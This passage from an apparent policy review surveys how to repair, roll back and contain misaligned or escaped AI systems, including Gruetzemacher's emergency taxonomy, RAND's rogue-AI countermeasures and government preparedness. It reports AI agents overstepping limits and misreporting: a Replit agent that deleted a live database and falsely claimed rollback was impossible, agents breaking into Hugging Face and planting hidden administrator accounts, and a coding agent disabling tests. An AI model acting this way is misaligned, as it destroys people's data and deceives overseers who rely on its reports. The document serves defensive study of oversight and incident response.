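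Models trained by a misaligned model may not have to be thrown away. When Askin and colleagues replaced the misaligned teacher with an aligned one, all three methods brought misaligned students back close to normal. But these were the same small models, which had already received good safety training, and the doubts about retraining the original model apply here too.

Faults can also spread without any training, through the notes, instructions and small programs that agents save for later use. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, found little evidence on how to repair whatever was derived from a bad saved item, or on whether the fault returns once the agent starts learning again. Researchers can show that an attack works with one successful example, but to show that a repair works, they have to check every place where the bad item might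 still have an influence. At OpenAI, one overlooked set of keys let later agents regain administrator access.

### Undoing what an agent did

In July 2025, a Replit agent building an application for Jason Lemkin, a software investor, deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent said that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and got his data back. Replit then began separating the databases its agent uses for development from the ones customers rely on.

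Lemkin recovered his data from a checkpoint, a stored copy of the system's state at a particular time. A checkpoint works only if the agent cannot delete it too, and restoring one also erases any good work done since. If a company saves a copy at midnight and its agent deletes the database at 3 p.m., restoring the copy loses 15 hours of entries unless a separate log recorded them.

Lemkin noticed the deletion quickly, but false records, like the thousands the agent invented, could be harder to repair if nobody noticed them for a month. Restoring an old copy would then erase a month of real entries, so the company would have to remove the false ones individually, which requires a log of who wrote each record. It would also have to find any reports or decisions that relied on the false records.

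Many actions take place outside the system that holds the checkpoint. If an agent orders 500 chairs, restoring the company's database removes the record of the order, but the chairs will still arrive. The company needs a compensating action, a new step that offsets the first, such as cancelling the order or returning the chairs. Compensating actions can cost money and often depend on other people's cooperation. They usually have to run in the reverse order of the original actions, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Restoring the database first is also unwise, because the company needs the record of the order to know what to cancel.

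Some actions cannot be adequately compensated for. A company can apologise for an email that revealed a patient's diagnosis, but it cannot make the recipient forget the diagnosis. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, similarly notes that rolling back a self-modifying agent restores its configuration but doesn't reverse what it has already done in the world. The practical answer is to require a person's approval for such actions or to delay them, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes so that they can still be stopped.

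### How often rollbacks work

The few measurements of how often rollbacks succeed come from test environments. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) upgraded the skills of a simulated robot arm and then disturbed it with noisy sensors, delayed movements or changed conditions. When performance deteriorated, the system could return to the previous version of the skill, which it had kept ready. This restored a safe, working state in an average of 79.6% of 240 attempts (five series of 48), so about 49 rollbacks failed.

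Preparation made a large difference. Qin and colleagues estimate that the success rate would have fallen to 58.3% without a check before each upgrade that recovery would still be possible, and to 52.1% without monitoring afterwards. They calculated most of these figures from the records of the full experiment rather than rerunning it.

In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that repairs faulty servers. Their system, GuardedAct, first tries each proposed repair on a simulated copy of the servers. It also scores each type of repair for reversibility, from 0 (impossible to undo) to 1 (easy to undo). The researchers based these scores on 30 past recoveries.

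| Repair | Reversibility score |
|---|---|
| Return a setting to an earlier value | 0.90 |
| Limit the number of requests | 0.45 |
| Send traffic elsewhere | 0.30 |
| Stop giving a service new work and let it finish what it has | 0.20 |
| Restart a service | 0.10 |

Restarts are common, but they score low because a restart can wipe whatever the service held in memory, and other services may fail while they wait for it. Responders who restart a machine to contain a misaligned agent may therefore be taking one of the least reversible steps available, and they may also lose evidence.

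GuardedAct combines this score, *r*, with the "blast radius" *B*, an estimate of how much the repair could disrupt other services. Its confidence that it can undo a repair is 1 − (*B*/*B*max) × (1 − *r*), where *B*max is the largest blast radius among the repairs being considered. It carries out a repair automatically if the result is at least 0.6, and otherwise asks a person. A restart with the largest blast radius scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.10, so a person has to decide. A restart with 40% of that blast radius scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 and goes ahead. One weakness is that a fairly dangerous repair can look safe if the alternatives are much worse, because the formula compares repairs only with each other.

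In 500 trials on a test version of a social network, 90% of attempted rollbacks succeeded with GuardedAct's checks, compared with 55% when the language model acted without them. The checks also reduced damage to previously healthy services from 25.6% to 5.2%. Part of the improvement probably comes from sending people the 35% of repairs that looked hardest to undo.

Neither experiment involved a misaligned system. The robot's sensors were noisy and the servers were overloaded, but nothing tampered with backups or, as Replit's agent did, lied about whether a rollback would work. The rates also cover only restoring a working system, which doesn't undo damage already done, such as a glass broken by a robot arm.

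### The Hugging Face break-in, repair by repair

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 called for all three kinds of repair. OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model responsible rather than trying to retrain it. That was probably right, because the model had trained for weeks in an environment where it could reach the internet and sometimes earned rewards for probing that environment. Anthropic's experience suggests that ordinary safety training might have improved how the model behaved in conversation but not how it behaved as an agent.

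OpenAI also shut down the models derived from it, but any other model that learned from these agents would need to be checked. Deleting the attack transcripts from that model's training data might not be enough if it shares the agents' base model and the data still includes thousands of their ordinary transcripts. News articles about the break-in are probably less of a worry, because Vetter and colleagues could do little with text written by people.

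The agents' actions were partly reversible. Hugging Face could rebuild its servers and replace its passwords and keys so that any stolen ones no longer worked. It could not restore the secrecy of the four private code repositories that the agents downloaded or the customer data they accessed. The agents had stored files on a third company's service, and although the companies could delete the copies they found there, they could not prove that no others existed. Hugging Face could still search the stolen code for passwords and weaknesses and fix those.

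## What could be done if a system escaped its developer's control?

OpenAI could stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face because they ran on computers it controlled. If an agent instead copied itself onto machines rented from cloud companies in three countries, and kept working after its developer switched off the original, the developer could do little more on its own. Cloud companies, network operators and governments would have to act, probably together and quickly.

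In May 2026, Gruetzemacher tried to work out which response would suit each kind of emergency. He considered only emergencies that threaten a catastrophe and did not cover how people would detect and confirm them.

### Sorting the emergencies

He first asks whether people could regain control at all. If they could, but only by making extreme sacrifices, they need a response plan. If they could not, no response plan would help, and the only useful work is what people did beforehand to keep the situation recoverable. In an emergency, responders may not know which case they are in until they have tried everything, so they would presumably respond either way.

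He then divides the recoverable emergencies into adversarial and accidental ones. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works to undermine human control. An accidental one arises from the way systems and institutions interact. For example, thousands of trading agents might react to one another so fast that they drain a market of money before anyone can intervene, although no agent was trying to. People can stop this by disconnecting the agents from one another, but an adversarial system would adapt to attempts to stop it.

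Accidents therefore call for circuit breakers, which are installed in advance, act automatically and reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when a reading leaves its safe range. Gruetzemacher wants AI circuit breakers to disconnect the system if the breaker fails. OpenAI's automatic shutdown did the opposite in September 2026, letting the run continue when the mechanism broke.

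He recommends escalating against an adversary through a series of increasingly drastic steps. A more senior person authorises each successive step, which stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. He borrows the idea from Cold War nuclear strategy, where escalation ladders helped governments show resolve while leaving room to back down. Here the steps are meant to keep the response proportionate and establish who may order each action.

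He subdivides both kinds of emergency by how deeply the systems have become part of the infrastructure people depend on.

| | Not deeply embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary with modest abilities | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is easy to contain | A swarm of simple agents spread across many devices |
| Highly capable adversary | A system that has just become independent and still relies on machines people can identify | A power-seeking system that resists control and may own money or physical assets |
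| Slow accident | Weakened oversight, with an easy way back | Years of growing dependence, until people lose the skills and authority to do without AI |
| Fast accident | A chain reaction like a stock market flash crash | Self-reinforcing behaviour across several kinds of infrastructure |

Speed can matter a great deal because a newly independent system has no reserves for a short time, and during that time responders could stop it by shutting down a few known machines.

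Circuit breakers are poorly suited to slow accidents. An automatic switch can react when a price falls 10% in a minute, but no sensor measures a ministry gradually losing the ability to work without its AI systems. Even if one did, the ministry would be unable to function if those systems were cut off before it had retrained its staff.

Responders may also find it hard to tell an accident from an adversary. The agents at OpenAI coordinated in ways nobody had designed, which looks accidental, but they also broke into other people's systems and created hidden administrator accounts. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he doesn't explain how to tell the two apart. Responders who reset a circuit breaker too soon would set an adversary free again, and those who mistook an accidental chain reaction for an adversary might keep essential services offline for weeks while they searched for it.

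### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher grades responses by how much infrastructure people would have to restrict.

| Class | Against an adversary | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant restrictions | Monitor more closely, isolate particular systems, use other AI systems as a countermeasure | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human approval for some steps |
| 1: significant restrictions | Divide or shut down networks, deny computing power, coordinate with other countries | Regulators order emergency shutdowns, divide national networks and ration computing power |
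| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shut down power and production, and accept catastrophic damage | Shut down systems in many countries at once and disconnect infrastructure across borders |

The most drastic Class 0 response is closing a single data centre. He expects the next step up to be much larger, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many. The agent that copied itself to three countries would probably need a Class 1 response from the start.

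A Class 2 response would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. He reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose power over its own future. He wants very high confidence that the threat is real, but concedes that such confidence may be unlikely to come quickly. He considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable at this level because a false alarm would be so destructive. He thinks the automatic measures in the last row would make sense only with extreme triggers, in case the emergency had already left people unable to act.

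### Containment, removal and recovery

Containment targets the things an AI system needs to operate widely. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies, roughly in order of how much harm people would suffer from losing them. Containment can succeed even if the system survives, as long as it can't act freely. If responders can't tell which machines the system is using, they may have to shut down many that it isn't using.

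Responders have to remove the system before anyone lifts these restrictions. Otherwise they will have gone through the shutdown only to end up where they started, much as OpenAI did when it rebuilt its server in July 2026 and restarted the tests with the same model. After an accident, removal might only mean disabling whatever let the agents coordinate. With an adversary, it could be extremely difficult, and most of the suggestions are precautions. Data centres could restart in a "safe mode" that runs little besides diagnostics. If responders had cut the power, they could disconnect the networks before restoring it, to keep the system contained. They could also replace the network and computing equipment altogether. Gruetzemacher thinks this would give almost complete confidence that the system was gone, but doubts that anyone would pay for it unless the damage was already close to existential.

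Containment does more damage the longer it takes to remove the AI system. Even a few days without digital networks could cause severe shortages, because supply chains rely on them for orders, payments and deliveries. Recovery would then have to repair the harm from both the shutdown and the AI system. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by whether it preserves legitimate government and leaves people free to change course later. By that standard, a country that restored electricity but left a small group with permanent emergency powers would have recovered badly.

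### Where the other plans differ

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who wrote Apollo Research's playbook, found that experts and lawmakers define loss of control quite differently. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes systems that deviate from rules set by their operators. That definition might cover the coding agent that switched off its company's tests, whereas Gruetzemacher's would exclude even the break-in at Hugging Face. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions will lead people to raise false alarms and miss real early warnings.

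One paper placed 12 scenarios from earlier writing on a graph of severity and persistence, meaning how hard it would be to stop the harm, with economic cost as a rough measure of both. The boundary between a minor deviation and a "bounded" loss of control is the level of economic damage at which US agencies treat a disaster as a national event. An advantage of this threshold is that officials already use it for floods and cyberattacks.

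Most of the playbook's practical steps come before an incident and concern the setting in which a system works, the tools it can reach and what it may do with them. For a hospital's AI scheduler, managers would ask whether a failure could spread to other systems, whether the scheduler needs internet access, and whether it could propose changes to the operating list without making them itself. Stix and colleagues focus on these questions because people can answer them without knowing exactly what a model can do or is inclined to do. They also want emergency plans that are easy to carry out, even if researchers solve alignment, because a system could malfunction for other reasons.

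Somani and colleagues published RAND's preparedness report in July 2025, four months before the playbook. They define loss of control as a failure of human oversight that could have catastrophic consequences, whether or not control would be hard to regain. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and they found that companies' safety frameworks took inconsistent approaches to escalation.

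Somani and colleagues propose that developers write and practise escalation procedures and build containment measures that work quickly. Governments would agree with developers on a definition of loss of control, track large computing resources, set up channels for staff to report dangers, and consider making incident reports compulsory. Somani and colleagues regard firewalls and malware detection as essential but possibly insufficient, and say containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

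A duty officer would struggle to apply any of these thresholds during an incident. Nobody knows the economic damage in the first hour, and people can conclude that a system is "outside anyone's control" only after trying to regain control. A directly observable trigger would work better. For example, a developer might have to call the government if copies of the system are still running 30 minutes after the developer orders a shutdown. This rule would produce some false alarms, but an unnecessary phone call does little harm.

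### Three options with global reach

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also from RAND, considers what the United States could do if a hostile system had spread around the world and posed an immediate, catastrophic threat. It covers only measures that might work globally and that the country could carry out alone at short notice. It leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, although Vermeer thinks they are probably critical to an overall strategy.

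The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The blasts would create electromagnetic pulses, which induce sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics on the ground. But a windowless, metal-clad building weakens the pulse about tenfold, and data centres may be among the better shielded buildings. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so the United States would need about 150 of them to cover a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, with pauses for the atmosphere to settle.

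Nobody can tell how well electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions would work against the system without trying them. The pulses would probably wreck power grids, which might reduce people's ability to fight the system more than the system's ability to operate. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the conditions for success are extremely unlikely to all be met at once.

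Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it has no central switch. The United States could try to make the largest network operators stop announcing which addresses they can reach, which would make most of the internet unreachable. But most of those operators are probably based abroad, and monitoring systems might reverse the change automatically. The US could instead target DNS, the system computers use to look up website names. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine are headquartered in the US. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Software also relies on website names much less than people do.

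Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has over 1,500 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Closing the busiest exchange points and groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer expects that even closing all the exchange points would slow the internet rather than stop it. The disruption would also harm banks, emergency services and industrial control systems. Disconnection would only contain the problem, so responders would still have to organise the system's removal, and do so without the internet.

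Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still disrupt the system, even if it kept spreading in some places. This seems right if the aim is to gain time, but a partial shutdown would be much less useful if responders had no plan for removing the system in that time.

The remaining option is to release other AI tools against the system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the hostile system and delete it. Such a tool could have more computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the hostile system had to steal what it used. But it might need as much independence as the hostile system to compete, and people could then lose control of it too. Vermeer considers these tools relatively more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. Gruetzemacher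 would reserve them for removing the system, because they cannot cut off its power or computing as quickly as a shutdown can.

Vermeer finds that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that preventing such a crisis is therefore essential. This conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that one country must act alone, worldwide and without preparation, which would make almost any emergency hard to manage. He says that plans agreed with other countries before a crisis could make better options available, including quick local and national shutdowns that would harm bystanders much less.

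### What governments have planned

The United States has at least rehearsed the decisions, in exercises that RAND ran. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played the president's top security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. At first they didn't know who was behind it. About a week later in the game, according to RAND's full report, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and spreading through the world's digital infrastructure with no known motive. The delay was realistic, since OpenAI and Hugging Face needed nine days to establish whose agents had broken in. The sessions tested how people advise a president, but not whether anyone could carry out the advice. Testing that would take a drill with real network operators and power companies.

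China has gone further in fitting AI into its ordinary emergency system. Its emergency law has four phases: preparing for disasters, watching for early signs of them, rescuing people, and rebuilding. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. However, most of China's AI rules are about harmful content and ordinary security problems, and a model that spread copies of itself would be a different sort of emergency.

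Zhang and colleagues suggest what each phase could include for more serious cases. Cloud companies would watch their machines for signs of a system copying itself and cut off its access to hardware. AI companies would suspend dangerous models, including the versions their staff use, and call on outside experts the authorities had approved in advance. Afterwards everyone would investigate without assigning blame, and practise with simulations of past incidents and near misses. These measures mostly supplement the paper's main proposal, which is for developers to decide in advance what safeguards to adopt when a model becomes dangerously capable. Zhang and colleagues compare this focus to working on fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

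China had a small test of its ability to restrict an AI system in early 2026, when companies and local governments rushed to adopt an agent called OpenClaw. The country's computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important data. Regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. They could do so because they had authority over those users and did not have to find and stop a system that was resisting control.

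Britain's arrangements have changed repeatedly. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, found that the government lacked "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and relied heavily on companies' voluntary promises (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). Gruetzemacher cites a 2026 review by the centre's researchers of gaps in how the government handles loss of control.

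Ministers' answers to Parliament early in 2026 suggest that planning had not gone far. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that a departmental register of AI risks included loss of control, but that the National Risk Register treated AI as a "chronic" risk, a category for medium- and long-term challenges. Asked what mechanisms coordinated the government's preparations for loss of control, Narayan (2026), in another answer headed *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to research at AISI, which may improve a response but doesn't establish whom a power company, for example, should contact.

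In July the prime minister abolished the department that kept the register. According to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026), Narayan joined the Cabinet as AI minister and a taskforce reporting to the prime minister took charge of AISI. These changes could speed up decisions in an emergency. After the Hugging Face break-in, the chair of the House of Commons' science committee asked Narayan what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

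Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, according to *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026). The government refused, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (Slashdot, 2026), which relays a BBC report. This is a good argument against relying on a national switch but a weaker one against having it, because Britain could still shut down copies in its own data centres and protect its own hospitals from a faulty model. Other countries would also have more reason to coordinate with a government that could do its part.

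By October the government had moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced work on how to respond to serious incidents with AI agents, which it expects could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. It also said it would consider adding near-miss reporting and protections against loss of control to the rules under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Later that month, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a new clause would let the government inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. These are still proposals, and the government has yet to work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out.

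### Acting on an uncertain alarm

A drastic response to a false alarm would itself be a disaster. Gruetzemacher suggests that governments use each class of response once the damage from an incident roughly equals the damage that the response would do. This keeps the response in proportion, but it leaves out the chance that the alarm is false or that the response won't work. Damage already done should count only as a sign of what is coming, because no shutdown can undo it.

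A response to an alarm is worthwhile when *p* × *e* × *D* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *e* is the chance that the response succeeds, *D* is the further damage it would then prevent and *C* is the damage it would cause. Suppose that shutting down a country's networks would cost $200 billion and, if the alarm is real, would have a 50% chance of preventing $1 trillion of damage. The government should act only if the alarm is more than 40% likely to be real, because 0.4 × 0.5 × $1 trillion is $200 billion. If *D* were no larger than *C*, the shutdown would not be worthwhile even if the alarm were certainly real and the response were certain to succeed.

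The chance of success matters as much as the quality of the alarm, and it is the weakest part of the plans. If the network shutdown had only a 10% chance of working, it would not be worth ordering even if the government were certain that the threat was real, because the expected benefit would be $100 billion and the cost $200 billion. Vermeer's doubts about a global internet shutdown therefore count against ordering one early as well as against relying on one. The calculation also leaves out who would be harmed by a shutdown. A government might save its own citizens by disconnecting a data centre that runs hospitals in another country.

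False alarms pose a different problem for automatic circuit breakers, because nobody checks an alarm before the breaker trips. Suppose 50 countries each install a breaker that shuts down all their large AI systems, and each breaker trips by mistake once in 20 years. The world would then have two or three mistaken national shutdowns a year on average. That might be tolerable if each shutdown lasted ten minutes, but not if each took a week to reverse.

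Experience in financial markets also suggests that circuit breakers can backfire. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker and suspended it within a week, after it had halted trading twice and investors seemed to sell faster as prices approached the trigger level. The exchanges could watch what happened and change the rules, but people designing a breaker for a loss of control over AI have no similar record to learn from. It would therefore make sense to begin with small, quickly reversible breakers inside single companies and data centres.

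### Resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the ways a society can adapt to dangerous AI into avoiding, defending and remedying. Avoiding makes a harmful use of AI less likely, defending stops that use from causing harm, and remedying limits the consequences once some harm has occurred. For example, a power company might avoid harmful use by keeping AI agents away from its grid controls. It could defend itself with equipment that rejects dangerous commands whoever sends them. If the power failed anyway, a hospital's generators would be part of the remedy.

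The generators would be just as useful if the government had cut the power on purpose. Gruetzemacher calls this resilience to containment, and he expects leaders to be more willing to order a shutdown if they know people will still have food, medicine and heat. Suppose food stores, spare medicines and backup power reduced the cost of the network shutdown in the earlier calculation from $200 billion to $50 billion. The government could then justify acting on an alarm that was 10% likely to be real, instead of 40%.

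He thinks this benefit applies only to adversarial cases, since a circuit breaker trips without anyone's authorisation. But its designers have to decide how sensitive it should be, and they can set it to react sooner if a false trip does little harm. Preparation should therefore help with accidents as well.

Food looks like the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Medical supplies and power need more work, and some places have particular weaknesses, such as a cold country's dependence on natural gas in winter. Much of this preparation would also be useful after a cyberattack or a severe storm. In its report on carrying out its Resilience Action Plan, the UK Government (2026) mentions a new Supply Chains Centre and a coming review of its emergency response law. Both could affect how long Britain could manage during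 a shutdown, though neither is specifically about AI.

Kelly reports the view that a kill switch would solve only half of Britain's problem, because British companies rely so much on foreign technology. A minister would hesitate to switch off a foreign model that hundreds of businesses depended on, and those businesses would suffer in the same way if another government switched it off first.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), offers some support for Gruetzemacher's claim that resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development. It presents resilience as a core part of a competitive national AI strategy rather than an obstacle to one. But by Gruetzemacher's own account, no state has yet acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe. Most politicians may not object to storing food, but few seem ready to pay for it.

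Gruetzemacher also wants to strengthen infrastructure so that fewer emergencies become impossible to recover from. Robots could have a hardware check that stops them working unless they regularly receive permission from equipment that humans control. Large power stations would keep a physical off switch that no software could override, and two people would have to prove their identity on site to restart them. He wants experts to compile a much longer list of such safeguards, but is unsure what organisation could manage the job.

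This approach is appealing because it does not depend on where the danger comes from. A power station built to ignore harmful commands would ignore them whether they came from an escaped system, a criminal or a confused employee. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to related work at RAND, points out that defences strong enough to stop a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would also protect against a government or company that used an obedient one to seize power. Such defences would make even models that anyone can download less dangerous.

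Saboteurs could also use the off switches. If one worker can reach a switch quickly in an emergency, so can a single intruder, and if restarting takes two people and several hours, an attack on a few large stations could leave a city without power for most of a day. Engineers would have to weigh that risk at each site. Governments could learn a good deal by first testing the switches at one station, after warning its customers and making sure the hospital generators are running.

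## Is damage limitation really neglected?

O'Brien and colleagues in 2023 and Gruetzemacher in 2026 both complained that researchers had written very little about what to do with a dangerous AI system already in use. They based this on their impression of the literature rather than a count. Others have counted recommendations, papers, staff and grants, mostly for different purposes, and their figures allow a rough test of the complaint.

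### What policy documents recommend

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) introduces the MIT classification that Popchanovska and colleagues compared with companies' responses to incidents. It covers 831 measures from 13 frameworks published since 2023 by governments, standards bodies and research organisations, and sorts nearly all of them into 23 types. These seven types include the most and least common.

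| Type of measure | Number | Share of all measures | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 15% | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 15% | 13 |
| Monitoring after deployment | 50 | 6% | 9 |
| Incident response and recovery | 30 | 4% | 9 |
| Incident reporting | 30 | 4% | 11 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 1% | 5 |
| Releasing a model in stages | 8 | 1% | 5 |

The frameworks contain more than four times as many measures for testing and auditing as for incident response, which seems to support the complaint that damage limitation is neglected. By the same reasoning, alignment would be even more neglected, because only nine measures concern it. In an earlier post with the same title, the MIT AI Risk Initiative (2025) highlighted how rarely the frameworks mention alignment.

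This is probably because these documents tell organisations which procedures to follow, while alignment is still largely a research problem. A framework can cover the work of hundreds of researchers in one line about aligning models with human values, but a page about audits may contain a dozen separate measures. The balance in research could therefore be the opposite of the balance in the frameworks.

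The totals also depend on how finely each document divides its advice. Two of the 13, from NIST and the British government, supplied 373 of the 831 measures, or 45%. Saeri and colleagues warn that the number of times a measure appears does not necessarily reflect its importance or how many organisations have adopted it. The last column of the table may be more informative, since it shows that nine of the 13 frameworks include incident response. Most people who write such guidance have therefore at least thought of it.

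### What researchers publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading companies and six American universities. They used a language model to help pick out the 1,178 about safety and reliability. The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Even among the papers on testing, only about 15–35% dealt substantively with systems in real use. The range is wide because the researchers used two AI models to sort the papers, and both left many unclassified.

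They also searched all the generative AI papers for terms related to risky uses and behaviour, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. After adjusting for shared authorship, they found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4% and 6% of the totals. These figures show that researchers pay little attention to deployed systems, but they are only indirect evidence of how neglected damage limitation is. A paper on false answers in hospitals would count even if it didn't help a hospital switch the system off, and the search terms did not include shutdown, rollback or recall.

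*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, sorts a year of papers and blog posts by research agenda, listing about 770 items in total. About a quarter are tests of models or attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and another quarter examine what happens inside models. Three agendas come closest to damage limitation.

- AI control, which tries to get useful work out of a model that may be working against its overseers, has 22 items.
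- Monitoring of models' written reasoning has 17.
- Filters and other safeguards around a running model have 6.

Together these make up 6% of the total. The survey lists no agenda for incident response, rollback or recall. However, its scope excludes resilience, policy, standards and automated cybersecurity, where much of that work would belong.

Some research on repairing models also appears under other names. The survey lists 17 items on emergent misalignment, the field that produced much of the evidence on retraining. It also lists 18 on unlearning (removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model) and 12 on tracing a model's behaviour to the training examples responsible. Most of the researchers behind this work probably weren't thinking about incident response, but a developer with a faulty model could use their results.

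Published papers are a poor guide to what companies do internally. An engineer who improves the on-call procedure has little reason to write a paper about it. A company that studies the harm its own product causes may have good reason not to publish the findings, since they could be used in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies with the best data on deployed systems have the weakest incentive to study the resulting harms in public. Outside researchers cannot easily do this research instead, because they mostly rely on press reports and chat logs that have become public. A university group can study alignment on an open-weight model, but it can study how OpenAI handled an alert only if OpenAI describes what happened.

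### Staff and money

In 2025 about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical safety work, according to a rough count based largely on organisations' team pages and publications. The technical group had been growing by about 21% a year and the non-technical group by about 30%. The count does not separate work on prevention from work on damage limitation.

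*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* counts more than 500 people as working, "in some sense", on adjusting models' behaviour during and after training, which is only one kind of alignment work. That is nearly as many as the other count found in all of technical safety. The difference probably comes from counting the companies' product teams, whose training makes a model both safer and more useful. But if those teams count as working on alignment, on-call engineers and security staff should count as working on damage limitation, which would make the imbalance look much smaller.

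Funding has grown faster than staff. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists donors who gave about $570 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. More than half of the money expected in 2026 is from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which planned to allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks. These totals are partly guesses and count some grants twice.

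The bulletin doesn't divide the money between prevention and response either. Open Philanthropy, a large donor, granted $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024, and 68% of it went to evaluations and benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, which cites an analysis from the forum LessWrong. Evaluations can help after deployment too, but they mostly inform decisions about whether to release a model.

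The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, expected to give $250 million in 2026 after giving nothing in 2025. It calls one of its main programmes "AI resilience", which sounds like damage limitation. Its *Resilience in the age of AI* describes four initial areas: engineered pandemics, the security of critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effect on young people. For model safety, it lists independent testing, stronger standards, and research that helps to avoid safety problems or to "detect and address them early". Only the last clearly includes responding to problems. The Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of resilience grants, but it had not published a list by 1 November, so outsiders cannot tell how much will pay for response.

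A few projects are much closer to damage limitation. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* includes a project by the Institute for Security and Technology on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. The institute plans to define warning signs, agree on common incident categories for companies, and work out which signs should lead to a coordinated response. Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also counts off-switches among his priorities. But the fund's largest announced prize, of $5–20 million, is for getting AI companies to inspect one another before deployment for security risks such as models escaping from test environments. Such inspections might have prevented some of the break-ins of 2026, but they would not have helped with the cleanup.

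### What companies promise in their safety policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that 12 AI companies have published on severe risks. The nine common elements it identifies include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights, and the timing of tests, but not incident response.

Nine of the 12 policies give conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and eight give conditions for halting development. These conditions mainly cover a model that becomes dangerously capable before the company has suitable safeguards. A company could follow them and still have no plan for withdrawing a model that passed its tests but later turned out to be misaligned.

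METR compared the policies to find what they share, though, and did not rate the companies' emergency plans. A company may keep its response plan in a separate document, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what companies promise in public than of how well prepared they are.

### How security experts ranked incident response

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society where further work would do the most good. Fourteen of them attended a workshop and rated the importance of possible projects. Seven others estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers searched for existing work on the same problem.

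Playbooks for responding to AI security incidents ranked third in the published list of the most cost-effective areas, but were not among the ten areas ranked most important. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

The scoring explains how playbooks could do so well on one list and miss the other. The researchers converted importance ratings from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 points, then averaged them. They calculated cost-effectiveness as:

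importance ÷ (effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

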